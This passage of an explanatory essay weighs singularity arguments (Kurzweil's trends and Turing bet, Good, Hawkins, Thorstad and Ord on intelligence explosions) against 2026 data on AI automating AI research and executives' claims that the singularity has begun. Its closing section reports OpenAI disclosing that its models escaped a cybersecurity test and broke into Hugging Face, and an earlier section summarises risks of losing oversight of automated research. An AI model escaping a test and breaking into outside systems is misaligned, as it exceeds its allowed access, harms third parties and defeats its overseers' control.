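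The three-dimensional circuits built from molecules that Kurzweil expected to take over haven't arrived. Manufacturers stack some silicon chips in layers, especially for memory, but AI still runs on integrated circuits. Because the old technology has lasted longer than he thought it would, his fifth step remains untested for the present generation of computers.

He told TWiT that his broader measure, calculations per second per dollar, had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, or about 56 doublings. In 2001 he had counted slightly more than 32 since the Second World War, so about 24 came in the following 24 years. If the two counts are comparable, which they may not be, computing kept improving at its 2001 rate. This supports Kurzweil against anyone who expected exponential growth to have stopped by now, but it counts against his third step, under which the doublings should have come faster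 and faster.

### Compute, efficiency and cost

AI has improved not only because of better chips but also because developers have spent much more money and found better methods. Most of the figures below come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November. The price comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and the figure for the length of training runs comes from an earlier analysis by the group.

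| Trend | Rate | Side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 times a year since 2020 | Kurzweil, so far |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times a year | Modis, since budgets can't grow this fast for long |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times a year, with a practical limit around 2027 | Modis |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | Kurzweil on continued growth, but not on acceleration |
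| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023 | Modis on slowing growth, though it is still very fast |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | More than tenfold lower in March 2025 than in April 2023 | Kurzweil |

The first trend depends mostly on rising spending, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, total computing grows about 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 that Epoch AI measured. If a training run costs $1 billion today and that cost grows 3.5 times a year, it would exceed $20 trillion after eight years, well over half of annual US economic output.

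Spending growth will therefore have to slow within a decade unless AI makes the economy grow enormously. With better chips alone, a tenfold increase in computing power would take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the recent pace. Kurzweil's third step allows for rising investment, but he doesn't explain how investment could keep growing faster than the economy that pays for it. The length of training runs will reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training a model for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, though developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

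Limits on spending matter less as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. The price of a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chips improving at the recent rate would have only about halved the price of computing in that time, so the rest of the fall must have come from more efficient models, better software and competition among sellers.

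The decline in cost varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 3.23 a year on a harder set. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. These gains fit Kurzweil's claim that software improves exponentially too, though he expected it to improve more slowly than hardware.

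The complexity brake is harder to test, because researchers would need a good measure of intelligence. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Allen could have pointed out that developers need exponentially more computing power to gain a steady number of points. Kurzweil could reply that models without this ability gained only 6 points a year, so progress sped up when a new method took over, much as his law predicts. A point on the index has no natural size, so steady gains don't show whether the underlying ability is growing steadily or exponentially. The evidence that a new method sped up progress is stronger, and it supports Kurzweil.

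### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the first wager of the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets project, set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor's argument resembles Moore's concern with bodies. He thought human intelligence depends on physical experience and emotion, which a machine couldn't pick up by reading.

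The test is much more demanding than most that go by the name. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial. All the candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges decide that it is human;
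- when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

Under the second condition, even a machine that judges can't distinguish from people could fail. If a fourth person secretly took the computer's place, that person would be no more likely than the others to rank near the top, and would fail by chance in roughly a third of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine their results, so the committee that runs the test may have to decide.

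In 2014, the organizers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried it and was not impressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims of success.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided much better evidence eleven years later. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they chose it 73 percent of the time. How a model presents itself evidently matters a great deal, since GPT-4o, without such instructions, was chosen only 21 percent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

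If each of the bet's judges had a 73 percent chance of mistaking the machine for a person, the machine would fool at least two of them 82 percent of the time. But a two-hour interview lasts 24 times as long, and a skilled judge could use the extra time to look for contradictions or for knowledge no single person has. Kurzweil told TWiT that a machine has to "dumb itself down" to pass, and that AI still had to work on having a consistent personality.

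Nobody appears to have held an official session, and the bet is still open. Kurzweil said in 2025 that he had expected people to disagree for about five years over whether machines were passing the test, and that this period had begun. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes such a disagreement. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85 percent in September 2025. Two months earlier, traders using play money had put Kurzweil's chance at 60 percent in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. Models have improved a lot since then, so both figures are probably too low now. The main risk for Kurzweil may be the ranking rule, or a model whose makers have trained it to admit that it is an AI.

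## I. J. Good and Jeff Hawkins on self-improving machines

Unlike Kurzweil's forecasts, I. J. Good's 1965 argument doesn't depend on a trend continuing. Jeff Hawkins expected people to build very intelligent machines but still thought Good's conclusion was wrong. For decades nobody could test either position. AI companies now use AI for a growing part of their own research, so some of the disagreement is now about quantities that can be measured.

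### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His argument takes up only a few sentences, which Thorstad quotes, and it has four steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
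4. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the 20th century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third follows from the definition. The problem is in the fourth, where Good left implicit that the process repeats, with each machine designing the next, as the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose human designers have a capability of 1, and successive machines reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each closing half of the remaining distance to 2. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2. Without a further premise about the size of the improvements, Good's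 "unquestionably" was too strong.

In 2010, Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers could then build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, machines become a thousand times more intelligent after 73 generations. That takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, or about six years if each takes a month.

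Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that the gap in ability between them was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, can't show that the thesis would hold through dozens of rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and skill at design differ. Good defines his machine as surpassing people at design, so the second objection doesn't apply to him, but the first does.

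### Hawkins's three reasons

Hawkins conceded a lot to Good. In his answer to the 2008 survey in Zorpette and Horgan's special report, he predicted that machines would be creative and use language, and that some would be self-aware. But he gave several reasons why their intelligence would not undergo runaway growth.

One of Hawkins's arguments was that intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training", and not just by the size of a brain or its algorithms. On this view, a new machine is like a newborn. However well designed it is, it needs time to learn about the world before it can improve on its designers.

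Training today's AI is slow and expensive, but a company has to train a model only once. It can then run thousands of copies, all with the original's experience, whereas every human engineer has to start from nothing. Hawkins's objection still raises the question of where new experience will come from. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. People may also find it hard to produce useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

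Developers partly get around this by letting a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but less well in biology, where somebody has to run an experiment. AI research is somewhere in between. An agent can change a training program, run it on a small model and measure the result within hours, but finding out whether the change also helps a very large model takes much longer. Hawkins's point about experience therefore applies only partly to AI research, the field that matters most to Good's argument.

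Hawkins also argued that exponential growth requires exponential consumption of matter, energy and time. This is true of bacteria and chip factories but less clearly true of software, because a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer resources. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every four and a half months, which is more than a sixfold increase a year. While that continues, AI can improve exponentially on a fixed stock of chips. It can't continue forever, because every program needs some resources to run.

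Hawkins's remaining reason was that computers can only get so big and so fast, and that self-improving machines would reach the same limits as any others, just a bit sooner. This may well be right, but it is hardly evidence against a singularity. If the limits are far above human ability and machines reach them within a few years, people would experience what Vinge described. Ord similarly points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress. Hawkins himself allowed that machines might overtake humans quickly. He needed to estimate how high the limits are, but he didn't.

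A Stanford course page, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), quotes another of his predictions, that there will be "no single godlike intelligent machine" but many kinds of machine for many kinds of problem. Good's loop doesn't require a single godlike machine, since many specialized programs would be enough if some of them specialized in AI research.

### The growth equation

The equation that Sandberg discusses makes the dispute more exact. For capability, I, it becomes:

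I′ = kI^p

Here k is the constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly present capability helps to produce more. If capability starts at 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is:

I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

When p is exactly 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential e^(kt). The table gives the results when k is 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
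| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Chalmers's thesis corresponds to a p of at least 1 if every generation takes the same time. Anyone who thinks the difficulty of progress grows faster than the machines' ability expects a p below 1. Good's followers and their critics disagree mostly about p, and the first five years of data would do little to settle the disagreement because the three curves are so close together over that period.

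A p above 1 doesn't necessarily mean dramatic change soon. The equation reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)k) years. If p is 1.1, that takes a hundred years, and after twenty years capability has risen to only 9.3, not much more than under exponential growth.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a version with much faster growth. Bostrom treated a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, p is 1. He also considered a case in which difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which makes p about 2, and in his example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support this case, he supposed that computing had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. The research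 needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so that history doesn't support a p of 2.

No real quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 a group of researchers fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The world now has a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad rightly uses the example to warn against extending such curves. But population did follow the curve for a while, rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. An equation for AI could likewise hold for a while before it failed.

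It is uncertain what would end an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network may both fall far short of what physics allows. Some knowledge may be missing from any data people can collect. Ord also allows that an explosion could stall early because of a weakness in the system that began it. An explosion could therefore end well below perfect reasoning, and two explosions might not end at the same level.

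### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the claim about growth, in a five-part argument.

He begins by arguing that believers owe strong evidence, because it would be extraordinary for growth to stay exponential or faster until machines exceed people as people exceed mice. That seems a fair starting point, but it applies less to people who make weaker claims. Chan and colleagues, for instance, use "intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Such a period could happen and end long before machines exceeded people by that much.

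Thorstad's second objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty is in the problem itself, so it would remain even if machines did the research.

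The third is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is that every technology has physical limits. Chipmakers already build transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

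Ord explains that the chess example is less clear than it looks. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and nothing about chess shows which description is right. The same goes for most measures of AI. One popular measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, could even become infinite without anything remarkable happening, if a model never failed at a fairly narrow kind of task.

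This weakens Thorstad's last objection but doesn't help believers much. Someone who says machines will be a thousand times more intelligent still has to explain what the number means. One way around the problem is to ask about the pace of research instead, such as how long AI companies would need to do what would now take them a year.

### Do more researchers outrun harder ideas?

The modern debate starts from Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Moore's law held despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. Human researchers are in limited supply, but if AI systems do the research, better AI means more researchers or faster ones. The debate is about whether their number would grow quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

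Economists describe this with a slightly longer equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

A′ = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labor. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers join. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers when its software is twice as efficient. The equation then has the same form as before, with p equal to 1 + λ − β.

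Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. If research labor grows by 10 percent a year for long enough, software quality grows by r times 10 percent a year. When r is above 1, software quality grows faster than the research labor that goes into it. Under full automation, better software adds to research labor, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

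Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

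If the same arithmetic is continued, software quality reaches infinity before the end of the 19th month, so the equation must stop being true no later than two months after its most striking prediction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down at the extreme, and that researchers have checked equations like it only against growth of a few percent a year.

The estimates of r are also uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values at which an explosion would fizzle out. The estimates measure research labor crudely, by counting authors on published papers. They also come from years in which computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the true r lower. On the other hand, the estimates leave out most improvements that developers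 make after a model's initial training, which would make the true r higher.

The λ of 1.40 looks odd too. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists normally assume a λ of 1 or less, because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. Chan and colleagues list this among the things that should slow an explosion. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, p would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. Refitting the data with that limit on λ would also change β, so this isn't a refutation, but it does show how much depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

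### Chips, experiments and waiting

Even if r is above 1, AI systems doing research still need resources. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems were as good as those experts and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and a model uses about half a million on a research task that takes a person a working day.

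These researchers' experiments would also need chips. Suppose 2,000 people now share a company's chips for experiments. If 20 million AI researchers had to share them instead, each would get one ten-thousandth as much computing power. More intelligent researchers would choose their experiments better, but many would surely have to wait to run them.

How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which nobody has established. If they can, the shortage is tolerable. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some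 properties of large models from very small ones, but small experiments would miss inventions that help large models much more than small ones.

The work that AI can't do also limits the speed-up. Thorstad's arithmetic is correct if AI's share of the work is fixed, but that share could grow. When AI can do 90 percent of a job, the limit is a tenfold speed-up, and when it can do 99 percent, the limit is a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that automation could overcome such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough, though they admit that there are no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Thorstad offers a tenfold speed-up as an example of a constraint, but it would already meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion.

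Ord's August 2026 paper is about the delay between one improvement and the next. A company has to design, train and test a system before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement. The usual equation leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately helped to produce the next.

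If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of them fit into the time available. A true mathematical singularity requires the generation time to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Halving it every generation is enough, as in Chalmers's calculation about computers that design computers. But if the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and the singularity never comes.

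Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are very short. An agent can rewrite the software tools that it works with in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He considers a sequence of stages plausible:

- progress is exponential at the pace of human research;
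- growth speeds up as machines take over and the loops get shorter;
- the loops reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate;
- capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Despite these arguments, an intelligence explosion could still be fast and harmful. Ord's result rules out infinite improvement in a finite time, but not very rapid improvement. If each round took a month and made AI 50% better, AI would be about 130 times better after a year.

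According to his paper, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite, although many people would take those three months for the start of a singularity.

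### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own automation. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) described the view from inside that company.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
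| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Days of work by AI agents for each day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

Anthropic's figures rose a great deal in a short time, but they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26 percent of Anthropic's work that AI completed had taken no time, and people had done the rest at their old speed, the whole would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or lower, because agents do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

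In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's figure of 3.1 as more than three days of research output for each human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, used the term "agent-workdays", which is less likely to mislead, since the number counts work that researchers gave to agents and doesn't mean that three agents replaced three people.

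Chan and colleagues also quote broader statements from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google says its people use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though how much depends on the task. These statements establish that AI is widely used, but they don't measure speed. Chan and colleagues warn that AI's success on tests doesn't always make people more productive at real work, and they call the companies' reporting incomplete and uneven.

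A better test would be the pace of AI progress itself. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by the middle of 2028 AI could complete research projects that would take a human expert several months. But automated research may not have caused the speedup, since the first reasoning models also appeared in 2024.

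In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic called "dramatically accelerated AI progress" imminent. This is a forecast, though, and companies write prospectuses partly to attract investors. AI could also contribute a lot to each new model while the models improve at the same pace as before, because the remaining problems are harder.

Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or more chips, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. They list successes, such as an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, and failures, such as debugging tasks that GPT-6 can't do but experienced researchers finish in hours or days. The companies' figures fit this assessment fairly well. They are evidence that Good's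 loop has started, but so far they don't show it accelerating by itself.

### What the September paper asks for

Chan's co-authors on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark help run companies that are trying to automate AI research. According to Kahn, Pachocki called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

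The paper describes three dangers. First, abilities that help attackers could arrive before society can prepare for them. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Second, people who no longer do the research could lose the skill to notice when AI systems go wrong, and a system with bad aims could pass those aims on to its successors. Third, a government or company with a lead of a few months could gain an overwhelming advantage. The paper also gives reasons the effects might be milder. For example, machines might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they are superhuman in general, and new technologies would still need factories, supply chains and permits.

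They want governments to find ways to slow or pause automated research, and to prepare emergency plans. Their most immediate request is for information about how companies divide their spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Only the companies have these figures, and outsiders can't estimate r properly without them. Ord suggests that governments might also require companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from problems with checkable answers.

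## The declarations of 2026 that the singularity has begun

By the fall of 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI companies' research, but nobody had shown that the research was speeding up by itself. Several technology executives still declared that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects most of their statements, and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) dates several of the earlier ones.

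| Speaker | Setting in 2026 | Claim | Meaning given to "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | January, on X | "We have entered the singularity" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind | May 20, after Google's developer conference | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | An event still ahead |
| Elon Musk | July 22, on X | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
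| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | July 25, on the podcast Relentless | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None on the podcast, but a gradual change in a 2025 essay |
| Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | August 19, in a letter to investors | It began on January 1 | A large break in long-run trends |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | October 17, in a lecture at the IMF's annual meeting | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |

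### Musk, Hassabis and Altman

Musk's posts were so short that nobody can tell which definition he had in mind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the July post was a reply to a post about recent advances in AI. About a week later, Musk added that AI was already superhuman at many things, a remark quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That is true, but it doesn't show that the singularity has begun, since pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic fifty years ago. Musk had also been saying such things since 2017, as Gary Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, so his posts give little help in dating the event.

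Hassabis was more careful. He called the AI agents of May a dress rehearsal, and even Marcus thought "foothills" was a safer word. Kahn places the remark on a Stanford podcast, so Hassabis may have made it more than once. In August he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day to focus on AGI as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Altman had made nearly the same claim a year earlier. In June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first prediction came true, most clearly in mathematics. But he described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he stressed was different from an AI system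 updating its own code without human involvement.

Altman left out that qualification on the podcast. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that now they were in it. He expected it to be hugely positive for the world.

Altman's gradual version is hard to refute. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the change begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, anyone can treat each new ability as another sign of it. An uneventful year wouldn't count against the claim.

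The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim. Shivam reports that Russell pointed out to Business Insider that only a month earlier, Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity requires machines to take over the research, the date Altman gave for a large part of that was still twenty months away.

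### Stripe and the first of January

Unlike Musk and Altman, the Collisons explained what they meant. Stripe (2026) told its investors that "singularity" was a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term, but that the company had "decided" that it began on January 1 and had operated accordingly since. Stripe had seen long-run trends shift sharply, including a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. This is closer to a planning assumption than a discovery, and it does not concern machines more intelligent than people.

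Stripe reported that its net revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 41 percent from a year earlier. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 percent, its biggest jump ever, and that incorporations through Atlas, its service for forming companies in Delaware, had more than doubled. By Stripe's figures, the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

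These figures describe Stripe's customers, who are not typical of the economy. The letter admits that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, and 88 percent of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies use it. An analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which Kahn cites, found a smaller change. The number of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed about flat. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. Some of the new founders may also be people who couldn't find a job.

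The letter also announced Stripe's largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to whichever AI model suits them. The amount of text passing through OpenRouter had grown 9 percent a week since the start of the year, a rate that would increase it almost ninetyfold in a year. Hardly anything in economic history has grown so fast, but a young company can do so by taking customers from others, and total use of AI surely grew more slowly.

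FT Alphaville's *the silicon god delusion* objected that the letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, and that AI's effects on productivity and employment were still barely visible. It asked whether the singularity was worldwide or confined to North America, Stripe's main market. The question is sarcastic but fair. A break in the trend for new firms is a real event, but economists in past decades would have called it a boom rather than a singularity.

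The Collisons expect much more to come. They ask readers to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times today's, but don't say when. Reaching that size would take 78 years at 3 percent annual growth and 24 years at 10 percent.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark made the most detailed case. He gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers in Bangkok, and published the text two days later. In *Import AI 477*, he defines the singularity as a time when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people find it hard to keep up (Clark, 2026). He believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun.

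Clark starts from the problem that ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad uses as an argument against the singularity. Clark thinks AI could overcome it by adding researchers very cheaply, since companies can copy an AI system at once, while he himself took almost forty years to make. He asked what would happen if the world's roughly 10 million scientists could direct a billion virtual ones.

For evidence that AI can do such work, he turned first to his own company, where researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Then he listed examples from science:

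- In mathematics, AI contributed core insights to solutions of famous problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Jacobian conjecture.
- In biology, researchers used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI are in trials.
- In robotics, AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment at a distance.

Clark thought the most important fact about these examples was that the same general model did the work in most cases. He also cited test scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent in October 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 2 percent to 94 percent in just under two years.

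He also described a test of GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The model first scored in the high eighties. When the organizers looked into its mistakes, it kept rejecting several of the experts' answers. The experts then found subtle errors in their own calculations, and the score rose to 49 out of 50. Even so, these were well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues, in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts also spend much of their time deciding which calculation is worth doing.

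Two tests also give some evidence on that kind of judgment. In one, described in Clark's *Import AI 482*, agents had to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that might have the physics wrong, and to give honest error margins. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. In the other, FrontierML, agents got money to spend on training small models for 21 tasks. With $200 a task, the best agent improved its score by 58.8 points and a human researcher by 66.1. The best systems are evidently close to skilled people at running experiments, and in some tests ahead of them.

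All this is good evidence that AI can do scientific work, but it doesn't establish that science as a whole has sped up. Clark mostly put the speed-up in the future, telling people to expect it "in the coming years". He said it could be delayed because there are too few laboratories, and because having many proposed drugs is of little use if doctors can test only a handful. Clark is one of the singularity's most prominent advocates, but he accepts here the same objection that Pinker made to Aaronson in 2022.

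Clark's economic scenario is milder than his language. He said US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI learns to do a broad range of tasks by itself and businesses adopt it quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) calls this an extreme scenario and puts current output at $30.77 trillion. The economy would have to grow about 9.4 percent a year for four years, which would be extraordinary for the United States but is roughly what China achieved for three decades. At that rate the economy would take almost eight years to double, whereas Hanson's idea of a singularity was an economy that doubles every month.

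Clark also urged caution in the lecture. He wanted the strictest human oversight of AI in biology, warned that people could lose control of automated AI research, and said companies would probably need rules for it. He asked how far people need to understand discoveries machines make. He thought the world should build laboratories and power plants quickly but develop the technology "slowly and deliberately".

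### The Hugging Face breach

Both July declarations came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman because the breach showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

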